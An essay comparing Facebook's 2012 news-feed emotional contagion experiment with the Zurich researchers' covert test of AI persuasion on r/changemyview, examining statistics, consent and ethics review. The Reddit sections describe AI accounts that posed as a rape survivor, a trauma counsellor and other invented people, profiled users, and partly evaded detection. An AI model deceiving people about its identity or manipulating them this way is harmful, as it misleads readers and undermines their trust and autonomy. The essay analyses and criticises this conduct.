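# Facebook's emotional contagion study and the Zurich AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

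## The Facebook news feed experiment: what was changed and what was found

The Facebook emotional contagion study and the University of Zurich's persuasion experiment on Reddit were field experiments on social media users who did not know they were being studied. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread through a social network. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers tested how well AI persuades by posting arguments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The arguments were written by large language models (AI systems trained on text that write replies to prompts). The experiments are worth comparing because both sets of researchers wanted to observe real behaviour in its usual surroundings and did not ask users for permission.

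Some terms recur throughout. Informed consent means agreeing beforehand to take part in a study, knowing what it involves. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards that researchers studied or deceived them, and why. An ethics committee reviews research on people before it starts; in the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. An A/B test compares two versions of a product by randomly assigning users to one or the other, usually without telling them.

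### What Facebook changed

Emotional contagion is the passing of an emotion from one person to another, often without either of them noticing. Psychologists had shown it in the laboratory, mostly between people who interact directly. It was much less clear whether it also happens among the users of a large online network. The best-known evidence came from a social network that researchers had followed for twenty years, but friends in such data may feel alike simply because they live through the same events. Some writers expected other people's happiness online to have the opposite effect and make readers feel worse about their own lives. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested the question experimentally in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked in Facebook's data science team and the other two worked at Cornell University. Cornell's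 part in the study became one of the disputed points in the outcry after publication.

Facebook users' friends write more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what appears in News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook added another filter. Software compared each post with the word list of a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which sorts words into categories such as positive and negative emotion. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word, so it could be both.

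Participants were selected at random by user ID from people who viewed Facebook in English. One experiment reduced the number of positive posts in participants' news feeds, and a parallel experiment reduced the number of negative ones. Each time a participant loaded the feed, every post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, with the exact probability set by the participant's user ID. A post omitted from one viewing could appear in an earlier or later one, and it remained on the friend's own page. Facebook did not change private messages or insert any content, and no researcher read the text of any post.

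Each experiment had its own control group. Removing posts changes a feed even if the posts have no emotional content, so people in a control group had to lose a similar number of posts, picked at random. That number differed between the experiments because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Removing a tenth of all positive posts takes away 4.68% of the feed, while removing a tenth of all negative posts takes away 2.24%.

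The outcomes Kramer and colleagues measured were the percentages of positive and negative words, as classified by LIWC, in each participant's own status updates during the week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once, for a total of some 620,000 people and 122 million words. This implies that almost 70,000 of the original participants wrote nothing and were not included in the analysis. The groups had not differed in emotional expression in the week before the experiment.

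### What the users then wrote

People whose feeds held fewer emotional posts wrote less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. Kramer and colleagues called this a withdrawal effect, so they compared percentages of words instead of raw counts. Their regressions gave more weight to people who were more likely to have posts left out of their feeds. The table gives the four results, with effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

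| Posts thinned out | Words measured | Change against control, in percentage points | t | d as printed | d recomputed from t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

All four changes are in the direction expected from contagion, but they are tiny. The largest is a drop of one positive word in every thousand. The average participant wrote just under 200 words that week, so this is about one fewer positive word for every five people. In *In defense of Facebook*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni compared the effect to a treatment that makes the average American man a twentieth of an inch taller. The drop in total writing was much larger, at 3.3%, or six or seven words per person.

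With 310,000 people in a comparison, a difference of 0.007 standard deviations is enough to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The statistician Andrew Gelman remarked, with some sarcasm, in *If you do an experiment with 700,000 participants* (2014) that a sample of this size guarantees significance and helps a paper into a prominent journal. The sample size gives good grounds for thinking that the two larger effects are real, but no grounds for thinking that they are important.

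The printed statistics also do not quite agree. For two groups of equal size, d is approximately 2t/√N, where N is the total number of people in both groups, here about 310,000. The last column of the table applies this formula. It reproduces three of the four printed values, but for the rise in negative words it gives about 0.01, while the printed value is 0.001. The calculation is rough because the original regressions were weighted, but weighting seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Dividing the change of 0.04 points by a d of 0.001 also implies that individuals' shares of negative words had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, but a share that averages under 2% cannot have a standard deviation above about 14 points.

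The bottom row has a similar problem: t = 2.19 corresponds to a p-value near 0.03, but the paper prints p < 0.003. Both look like decimal-place errors, and neither reverses a result. They matter because Kramer and colleagues quote the 0.001 figure when they discuss how small their effects are, and because both errors fall on the cross-effects, the changes in the opposite emotion from the one Facebook reduced in the feed. Their case that feelings really spread relies heavily on those two results, one of which is weaker than it appears in print.

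### From words to feelings

The paper drew its conclusion about emotions from data about words, and much of the early criticism concerned the way LIWC counts them. Smithsonian magazine's *Facebook’s Mood-Manipulation Study Wasn’t Nice But It Also Wasn’t Very Good Science* reported psychologist John Grohol's view that counting words works tolerably for books and essays but fails on short status updates, where it also misses sarcasm and emojis. An article in The Conversation gave "I would love you to be quiet" as an example of a sentence that would score as positive. "I am not happy" would also score as positive under the one-word rule.

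This objection is right about individual posts, but it weakens the experiment less than critics supposed. Facebook assigned people to groups at random, so sarcastic people were presumably in all of them. Errors that are equally common in the treated and control groups do not normally create a difference between them. If anything, a bad word list would make the measured effect too small.

It is harder to establish whether emotion words reflect feelings at all. Kramer and colleagues wrote that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being, citing three earlier studies. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, found little support for this in those studies; in one of them, LIWC had failed to distinguish groups conveying negative emotion from groups conveying neutral emotion. He then asked 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users to report their feelings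 repeatedly over a week. The users' own ratings of how emotional their posts were had a low to moderate correlation with how they had been feeling. When LIWC rated the posts instead, the correlation fell to 0.09 on Facebook and 0.06 on Twitter, neither distinguishable from zero. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the median Facebook post in his sample had eight words, one of which was in LIWC's emotion dictionary.

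Other studies have found much the same. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (Beasley and Mason, 2015) reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 between emotion words and reported emotion. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (2019), Kross, Verduyn and colleagues found in four studies of young adults that feelings during the day neither predicted the use of emotion words on Facebook nor were predicted by it. Human judges who read the same posts did predict how the writers felt, so the posts contain emotional information that word counts mostly miss.

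Because word use is a poor measure of feelings, the 2012 result is harder to interpret than the critics suggest. Suppose that a change in feelings of one standard deviation moves word use by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the shift of 0.02 standard deviations in word use came about through feelings, then feelings must have shifted by 0.2, which is ten times the published effect and no longer trivial. But word use may instead have changed without any change in feelings. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, since nobody asked the participants how they felt.

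There are at least two such routes. People may imitate the words they have just read, or they may conform to what seems fitting. Yarkoni gives an example of the second in *In defense of Facebook*. A user logs on to post about an awesome day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has died, and decides not to. The user need not feel any sadder to think that boasting would be inappropriate. The effects are so small that a few such decisions among thousands of people would be enough to produce the whole result.

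Kramer and colleagues anticipated the argument that people were simply imitating the words they read. They wrote that mimicry might explain why people who read fewer positive words wrote fewer themselves, but it cannot explain why they also wrote more negative ones. They also argued that people were responding to their friends' emotions rather than to good or bad news. Bad news generally provokes a stronger response than good news, but removing positive posts and removing negative posts had effects of about equal size.

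In a 2016 journal article, Panger identified a gap in the reply on mimicry. Removing positive posts raises the proportion of negative posts among those that remain. In a feed of 1,000 posts, of which 468 are positive, 224 negative and 308 neutral, removing half of the positive posts leaves 766 and raises the negative share from 22.4% to 29.2%. A user who only copies the tone of the feed will then write more negative words. The control group does not rule this out, because omitting posts at random leaves the proportions unchanged.

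This arithmetic assumes that no post contained both positive and negative words, but some certainly did. Kramer told Panger by email in 2015 that he did not know how many. If 10.5% of all posts contained both (46.8% of 22.4%), removing positive posts would leave the negative share unchanged, and if more did, the share would fall. Panger thought the share had probably risen, but long posts have more room for both kinds of word, so a figure above 10.5% is possible. The reply to the mimicry objection would then regain some of its force. Panger also made an argument that does not depend on this figure. The paper treats positive and negative emotion as largely independent, and if they are, a lack of one gives no reason to expect more of the other. If they are linked, imitation could show the same link. On balance, the cross-effects do not rule out imitation, and this evidence does not prove that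 emotions themselves passed between users.

### Other evidence on contagion online

Research with other designs makes some form of online contagion fairly plausible, though much of it has the same weakness of measuring emotion by what people wrote. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer also co-authored, used the weather as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of posts by their friends in other cities where it was not raining. According to UC San Diego's *Facebook Feelings Are Contagious, Study Shows*, each additional negative post led to 1.29 more among friends and each additional positive post to 1.75 more, after the researchers excluded posts about the weather.

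In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed 3,800 Twitter users for a week without altering anything. In the hour before users posted a negative tweet, 21.6% of the tweets from accounts they followed were negative, against a baseline of 17.3%. The gap for positive tweets was similar. But people tend to follow others who resemble them, and Ferrara and Yang accepted that contagion was only one possible explanation. *When It Rains, It Poors* (Leboeuf, Linden-Andersen and colleagues, 2017), a small conference study that used human coders instead of software, reproduced the negative half of the Facebook result but not the positive half.

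Studies that ask people about their feelings are more relevant. In *Emotional contagion in online groups as a function of valence and status*, Kane, van Swol and Sarmiento-Lawrence found in a preregistered experiment that a chat partner's emotional language changed what participants felt as well as what they expressed. But a live chat is a direct interaction, and the Facebook paper's distinctive claim was that seeing friends' posts is enough, without any interaction. Panger found little evidence for that narrower claim. Facebook posts in his sample were more positive and more energetic than daily life, yet people browsing Facebook mostly reported being calm, a little bored and slightly less positive than at other times.

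*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which Hancock also co-wrote, is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2012 experiment with a better measure of emotion. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, who gave informed consent and installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. For seven days, the extension showed some of them fewer, and others more, of the political posts that a language model had classed as hostile to opponents or to democratic norms. Participants rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short questionnaires inside the feed. Anger fell by 5 points and sadness by almost 4 among those shown fewer of these posts, and rose by 5 and 4 points among those shown more. Calm and excitement did not change, and the differences in emotion were no longer significant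 by the survey after the experiment.

These are reported feelings, and the changes are large enough for a person to notice. They show that reordering a feed can alter moods for a short time, but they are weaker evidence for contagion in the strict sense, because someone who reads a partisan insult may well be angry at the insult rather than catching the writer's anger.

### Small effects at a large scale

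Kramer and colleagues conceded that their effects were small but argued that they still mattered, because many daily experiences affect mood and the change to the feed was "minimal". It is hard to judge whether the change was minimal, because they did not report how many posts people lost on average, only that the chance of an emotional post being omitted ranged from 10% to 90%. Yarkoni thought the procedure removed a substantial part of the emotional content. If he is right, the tiny response suggests that feeds have little effect on what people write.

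The researchers' main argument rested on Facebook's large number of users. They calculated that even an effect of d = 0.001 would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013, and because emotions affect physical health, they saw a possible concern for public health. The multiplication is sound, and if 0.001 is a misprint for 0.01, the smallest of their effects was larger than they thought. But the result is a count of words, and an effect on health would require that people's feelings had also changed and that the change lasted as long as the feed stayed altered. The experiment could not establish either, because it ran for only one week and the researchers never asked anyone how they felt.

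## The Reddit experiment: how the AI accounts worked and how persuasive they were

The Zurich researchers ran their experiment on r/changemyview, a forum whose users announce when someone has changed their mind. This gave them a more direct signal than the word counts from which Facebook's researchers had to infer feelings. r/changemyview is a subreddit, one of the topic forums that make up the discussion site Reddit. It opened in 2013 and had about 3.8 million members at the time of the experiment. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply has to challenge at least part of that opinion. When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster can award it a delta (∆). The forum displays each user's total, and regulars consider deltas an honour.

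The forum also bans bots and AI-written comments unless users disclose them, and the researchers did not disclose theirs. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a note in which they admitted breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

### How the accounts produced their replies

The researchers described their design in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Their main criticism of earlier work on AI persuasion was that it lacked ecological validity, meaning that the study settings did not closely resemble the real situations they were meant to inform. Many earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew researchers were observing them.

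Over four months, the Zurich accounts commented on 1,061 posts. Software first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might not have had. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
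- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments that had won deltas in the past.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions for profiling users, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

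The system generated 16 candidate replies for every post, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content before they went online.

### How often users awarded a delta

The researchers measured success by the persuasive rate, the share of comments that received a delta. They compared it with the rate for human commenters on the same forum. The last column of the table is a worst-case calculation, explained below, that allows for deleted posts.

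| Replies | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Multiple of the human rate | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 6.7 | 0.08 |
| Generic AI | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 6.2 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 3.3 | 0.04 |
| Human commenters | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 1 | – |

The data do not show that personalised AI was the most persuasive kind, although The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* presented it that way. The researchers analysed 478 posts, or about 160 per condition, so the gap between the personalised and generic replies was roughly two deltas. The margin of error on that gap is about eight percentage points in either direction, so personalisation may have made the replies somewhat more persuasive or slightly less so.

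The profiling may have made so little difference because a post arguing for an opinion already reveals a good deal about its author. The AI may therefore have had most of the useful information even when writing generic replies. The guesses may also have been wrong. The researchers did not report checking them against what users said about themselves.

The weaker result for the fine-tuned model is more surprising, since it was trained on comments that had won deltas. But the conditions also differed in which models wrote the replies. The fine-tuned replies all came from a version of GPT-4o, while the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Imitating successful humans may have been a poor strategy, or the judge may have had less varied drafts to choose from.

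### The comparison with human commenters

The result that attracted the most attention was that AI replies were "between three and six times" as persuasive as human ones. The experiment was not designed to establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply but assigned none to human writers. Their human baseline came from people who chose which posts to answer, when to answer them and how much effort to put in.

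The baseline favours the humans in one way, because the researchers counted a human reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it. Other differences favour the AI. Each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts, while the human average includes hasty replies. The AI accounts also avoided posts about recent events, and the researchers did not say whether they excluded such posts from the baseline. This could matter because the experiment began in the month of a US presidential election, and people posting about the candidates may have been harder to persuade than people posting about teachers' pay. The researchers did report that the results held after they adjusted for how quickly replies appeared, and that they were similar across topics.

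The researchers also ranked the AI against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile among all these users, and in the 98th among those who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year. The researchers wrote that this approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, but the ranking is based on only about 29 deltas.

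A more serious problem is that the researchers dropped any post that someone had since deleted, which removed 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%). Deletion was probably related to how persuasive the AI reply was, so dropping these posts could bias the results. A poster who is fed up with the replies might well delete the discussion, while one who has just thanked a stranger for a good argument has little reason to.

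In the worst case, none of the dropped posts earned a delta. If each condition also lost the same share of its posts, multiplying the published rates by 478/1,061, or 0.45, gives about 0.08 for personalised replies, 0.08 for generic ones and 0.04 for the fine-tuned model. The personalised and generic replies would still be about three times as successful as human comments, but the fine-tuned model would be only one and a half times as successful, a difference that could be due to chance. This calculation leaves the human rate unchanged, though that rate could also be too high if the baseline excluded deleted posts. The researchers did not specify whether it did.

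### How many comments and how many deltas

The total number of deltas would help show whether the worst case is realistic. The published rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. The Decoder reported 137 deltas on 1,783 comments, but it named no source, and neither of those figures appears in the researchers' abstract.

The figure of 137 deltas is plausible, though. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) mentions public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account, which would mean a total of 78 to 156 for the 13 accounts that stayed visible on Reddit for the whole experiment. If 137 is right, the accounts won 67 deltas outside the analysed sample, almost as many as within it. If all 67 had come from the 583 dropped posts, the rate there would have been about 11%, not far below the 15% on the posts that the researchers kept. Some probably came from other threads, but it would be odd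 if the dropped posts had produced none. The true rates are therefore probably between the worst case and the published figures.

The comment totals differ partly because they cover different things. The researchers' evaluation covered 1,061 posts, while moderators gave a total of about 1,700 comments. After the experiment became public, Reddit authorised the moderators to release an archive, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads, about 450 more threads than the evaluation had posts. The archive covers five subreddits, so some of its comments were made outside r/changemyview. Others may date from after the researchers wrote their abstract, which they did while the experiment was still running. It is less clear why the archive has fewer comments than the other totals, though deleted comments may account for some of the gap.

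The archive has almost exactly one comment per thread. The accounts mostly posted a single argument in each, so the experiment tested one-off comments much more than debate.

### What a delta measures

Even an accurate count of deltas would not show how far anyone's beliefs had moved. The researchers' abstract includes a lightly edited example from the forum. A user argues that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects in high demand. A commenter replies that this would cause resentment among colleagues, and the user awards a delta, thanking the commenter for raising factors the user had ignored. The user may still have favoured higher pay. Users award deltas publicly, on a forum where people value open-mindedness, and can do so to acknowledge a good point as well as a change of mind. The researchers did not survey posters before the exchange or contact them later.

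Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a later field experiment that did measure attitudes, found that covert AI persuasion had a very small effect, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. An important difference is that its participants did not know their chatbot was trying to persuade them, whereas users of r/changemyview had asked for counter-arguments and were deceived only about who was making them.

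Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, criticised the researchers for not controlling for bots and trolls, and suggested that AI may have been persuading other AI. This is possible, but it affects the comparison with human commenters less than it might seem to, because they were answering posts on the same forum, including any written by bots. The comparison would be distorted only if bots awarded deltas more readily to AI replies than to human ones, and nobody has shown that they did.

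The Zurich experiment therefore gives fair evidence that AI replies were more persuasive than the average human comment on this forum, but it does not reliably show how much more. It also lacked a head-to-head comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made one in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters.

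### False identities

Besides presenting arguments, the accounts posed in many comments as people with a personal stake in the subject, which the researchers left out of their abstract. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives several examples. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account posed as a survivor of statutory rape and described being targeted at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another wrote "as a Black man" and dismissed Black Lives Matter as a movement that algorithms and media corporations had made popular. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

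Moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse. The Decoder lists invented doctors, lawyers and veterans, and a supposed surrogate mother who argued against banning paid surrogacy. One moderator told Retraction Watch that these accounts broke Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation and the forum's own rule on AI.

The researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. If they did, they approved a comment in which the AI posed as a rape survivor and another that, according to The Decoder, argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. They evidently did not consider a false identity harmful in itself.

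The public archive does not record which condition produced which comment, so outsiders cannot check whether the AI accounts' invented identities were more common in any one condition. The Decoder tentatively blamed the personalised condition. As the researchers described it, though, personalisation meant giving the model information about the poster, which did not require the model to invent a life story of its own.

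Jaidka and Ahmed used the archive to estimate how often the accounts employed such tactics. They classified 42.9% of the 1,532 comments as claiming an identity and 46.1% as referring to the other person's identity. Two-thirds of the comments did at least one. The accounts appealed to personal experience in 64.7% of comments. Where this classification is correct, the experience was fictitious, because a language model has not worked in a shelter or raised a child. The accounts relied on formal qualifications in only 3.9% of comments.

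These percentages call for some caution because an AI model, Llama 3.3, did the coding. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. They also report high agreement between the model and two human raters, but on a different set of labels, for cognitive biases in the arguments. The 46.1% figure also seems to overstate personal targeting, because their published examples include comments that merely mention teenagers, American tourists or "Abrahamic faiths" and are not necessarily aimed at members of those groups. The 42.9% figure is more informative because it concerns what the accounts claimed about themselves.

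Jaidka and Ahmed also concluded that the AI accounts argued very differently from people. Nearly all of the AI comments made some claim to authority, whereas most human counter-arguments in earlier studies of r/changemyview made none. However, those studies looked at other threads, so a difference in topics could account for part of the contrast. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93.3% of the AI comments disagreed with or corrected the poster's view, which is less striking because the forum requires direct replies to disagree with something.

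The false identities make the persuasion rates harder to interpret. A survivor's testimony gives readers a reason to change their minds that an anonymous argument lacks, and an honest human commenter won't have a relevant life story for every discussion. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from better arguments and some from false evidence. The researchers could have compared the success of comments with and without identity claims, but they did not report doing so. Their results are still relevant to what a dishonest operator could achieve, but are much less informative about how persuasive AI would be if it had to tell the truth about itself.

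### Who noticed

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and they took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities unnoticed. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator of the forum, told the podcast Community Signal that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot while he was still an ordinary member. He first took it for part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as propaganda. He did not report it, so the researchers' statement may be literally true even though at least one user was suspicious.

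Reddit's automatic filters were considerably better than its users at detecting the AI accounts. The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow-banned account can still read and post, but other users do not see what it writes. The archive has comments from 33 accounts, so Reddit had hidden at least 20 of those accounts, and ordinary readers may never have seen some of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed.

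It is not clear what the filters detected. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had caught "many of these fake accounts" but had not known about the experiment. The filters may have reacted to how the new accounts behaved rather than recognising AI-written text. The 13 accounts that escaped them posted for months, at a combined rate of 10 to 15 comments a day. The researchers called this negligible on a forum that averaged 7,000 comments a day. The low rate also made the accounts hard to find by hand. MacGregor doubted that the volunteer moderators, who already had a backlog of reports, would have had time to act even if he had reported his suspicions.

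## How each study was reviewed, and what changed afterwards

The Zurich researchers submitted their plans to a university ethics committee before they began posting, but no ethics committee looked at the Facebook experiment until it was over. Both teams maintained they had met their obligations. The Facebook team said users had already consented, and the Zurich team said the committee had accepted that asking users for consent was impractical.

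### When researchers may go without consent

The main US standard for research with human subjects is the Common Rule, a federal regulation that binds federally funded research and institutions that adopt it for their other work. According to Relias Media's *Special Report*, it did not bind Facebook, which took no federal research money and was not seeking approval for a drug or medical device. It does not normally bind a Swiss university either. But Cornell was subject to it, and the journal that published the Facebook paper expected authors to follow it. Its conditions are also useful for judging both experiments.

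The version in force in January 2012 appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2011). Researchers had to tell people that they were taking part in research, and explain its purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks. They also had to say that anyone could refuse or stop without penalty. An ethics committee could waive consent, meaning that it could allow researchers to go without it, if it documented that four conditions held:

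- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- The research could not practicably be carried out without the waiver.
- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) keeps all four conditions and adds a fifth for research that uses identifiable private information. It must be impracticable to do the research without that information in identifiable form.

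Minimal risk means, roughly, no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life. Facebook's filter arguably stayed within that limit, since an algorithm was already choosing what people saw. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* reported the view that a university board would probably have approved the study. However, the researchers learned how small the effect was only after the experiment, and the paper doesn't mention any attempt to exclude children or people with depression. The Reddit users had asked for counter-arguments, so being contradicted was an ordinary experience for them. An invented rape survivor's testimony is harder to call an ordinary risk, particularly in a discussion that real survivors might be reading.

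Whether consent was practicable depends on how one states the research question. In replies to the forum's users, which The Washington Post quoted, the Zurich researchers argued that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. Consent is impossible by definition if that is the question, but not if the question is how well AI persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent but did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had language models argue for conspiracy theories. Their consent form warned of inaccurate information, and they corrected the false claims afterwards. Facebook could similarly have asked users to join a pool for unspecified experiments, though volunteers might have differed from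 other users.

The condition on rights and welfare is the hardest one for the Zurich study to meet. The forum's rules gave users reason to expect that AI accounts would be disclosed. The profiling may also have broken data protection law, and Zurich's data protection commissioner raised this concern in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Facebook had made no comparable promise about which posts it would show, although its experiment also affected the friends whose posts it held back.

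Neither team debriefed participants individually. Kramer and colleagues do not mention telling anyone afterwards. The Zurich researchers told the moderators, who then told the forum. The fifth condition was not yet in force in 2012, and it might not apply to the Reddit study either, because the posts used for profiling were public. If it does apply, the researchers could say they needed the profiles to test personalisation, but they did not need them to test whether AI can persuade people.

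A committee could therefore have defended a waiver more easily for Facebook than for Zurich, provided that Facebook debriefed its users, but Facebook never applied for one.

### Facebook's claim of consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that their work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept before opening an account, and that accepting it constituted informed consent. The policy in force during the experiment dated from September 2011. According to *Consumer Cases*, from the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, it did not mention using people's data for research, testing or analysis. In May 2012, four months after the experiment, Facebook added a line allowing it to use information for "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement".

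Discover described the addition of "research" to Facebook's user agreement as a quiet change, but Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* noted that Facebook had posted a marked-up copy showing what was new. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, quoted the company's response that the policy gave consent whether or not it contained the word "research".

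The missing word embarrassed Facebook, but even with it the policy would have fallen well short of informed consent as the Common Rule describes it. The new line covered how the company could use information it received, not whether it could alter what people see to find out how they react. Users still did not know the purpose, length or possible risks of any particular experiment, and they could refuse only by leaving Facebook.

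### Cornell's part

Cornell's ethics board decided that it had nothing to review, so it never approved the experiment. The university explained why in a statement of 30 June 2014, reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). Facebook had conducted the research independently, and Hancock had seen only results, never user data, so the board concluded that he was not "directly engaged" in human research. When the authors submitted their paper, they had given the journal a slightly different reason, which was that Facebook had run the experiment "for internal purposes".

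Both reasons have some merit. The Facebook paper describes the experiment as one of the tests the company ran to improve News Feed, in this case a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Under federal guidance, whether an institution must review a study depends mainly on whether its staff intervene with participants or obtain identifiable information about them. VentureBeat reported in its article *Cornell University* that the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review the study.

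But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, while Cornell described its two researchers' early role as "initial discussions". Both can be true only if those discussions helped to shape the design, and so took place before the experiment. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* gives a different impression, stating that Hancock began work on the results after Facebook had finished. A smaller mismatch is that Cornell said its researchers had analysed the results, but the paper credits only Kramer with analysing the data. Perhaps he ran the statistics and the others helped to interpret them.

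A correction in July 2014 added that Guillory had been a graduate student at Cornell under Hancock at the time of the study, so both academics were at an institution covered by the Common Rule. Cornell may still have applied the rule correctly. If it did, the rule has a considerable gap, because university researchers can help design an experiment on people and a company can run it without any ethics committee seeing it first.

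### The journal and the regulators

The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also published an expression of concern that month. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that obtaining consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most cases, and that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with those principles. He defended publication on the grounds that Facebook was not obliged to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the data. He did not dispute the findings, fault Cornell's decision or retract the paper.

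This reasoning seems to leave the journal's policy with little force. The journal required adherence to the Common Rule, but it accepted an experiment run without the consent the rule normally requires, on the grounds that the rule did not bind the company that ran it. A journal can set a higher standard than the law for what it publishes.

Kramer had replied publicly on 29 June 2014. According to Know Your Meme's *Facebook Emotional Contagion Experiment*, he explained the method, apologised for any anxiety the paper had caused, and conceded that the benefits of the research might not have justified that anxiety. Privacy advocates, including EPIC, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The commission, following its usual policy, would not tell Discover whether it was investigating.

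In September 2014, law professor James Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry asked Maryland's attorney general to enforce a 2002 state law against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had also experimented on its users. The law applies the Common Rule's requirements to research on people regardless of who funds it, so if they read it correctly, Facebook's private funding was no defence. Neither their complaint nor EPIC's led to any publicly known enforcement action over Facebook's experiment.

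In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced clearer guidelines, training for staff and an internal review panel. Research proposals that involved particular groups of people or deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, would receive closer review. The panel included Facebook's researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff. The company did not promise to ask users for consent. Two employees described the process in more detail in a law journal in 2016. Unlike in 2012, a study like Kramer's would now need review before it started. But the reviewers worked for Facebook, and outsiders could not check their decisions.

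The bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media's report that attacking Facebook might lead companies to do such research in secret. A company that tests its product without publishing the results avoids a journal's scrutiny, and an internal panel does little to change that.

### What the Zurich committee was asked to review

Swiss law left a similar gap. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, a guide for applicants to the faculty's ethics committee, explains that the national Human Research Act covers research on disease and on the structure and function of the body. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside the Act, so they go to the faculty committee instead of the cantonal one.

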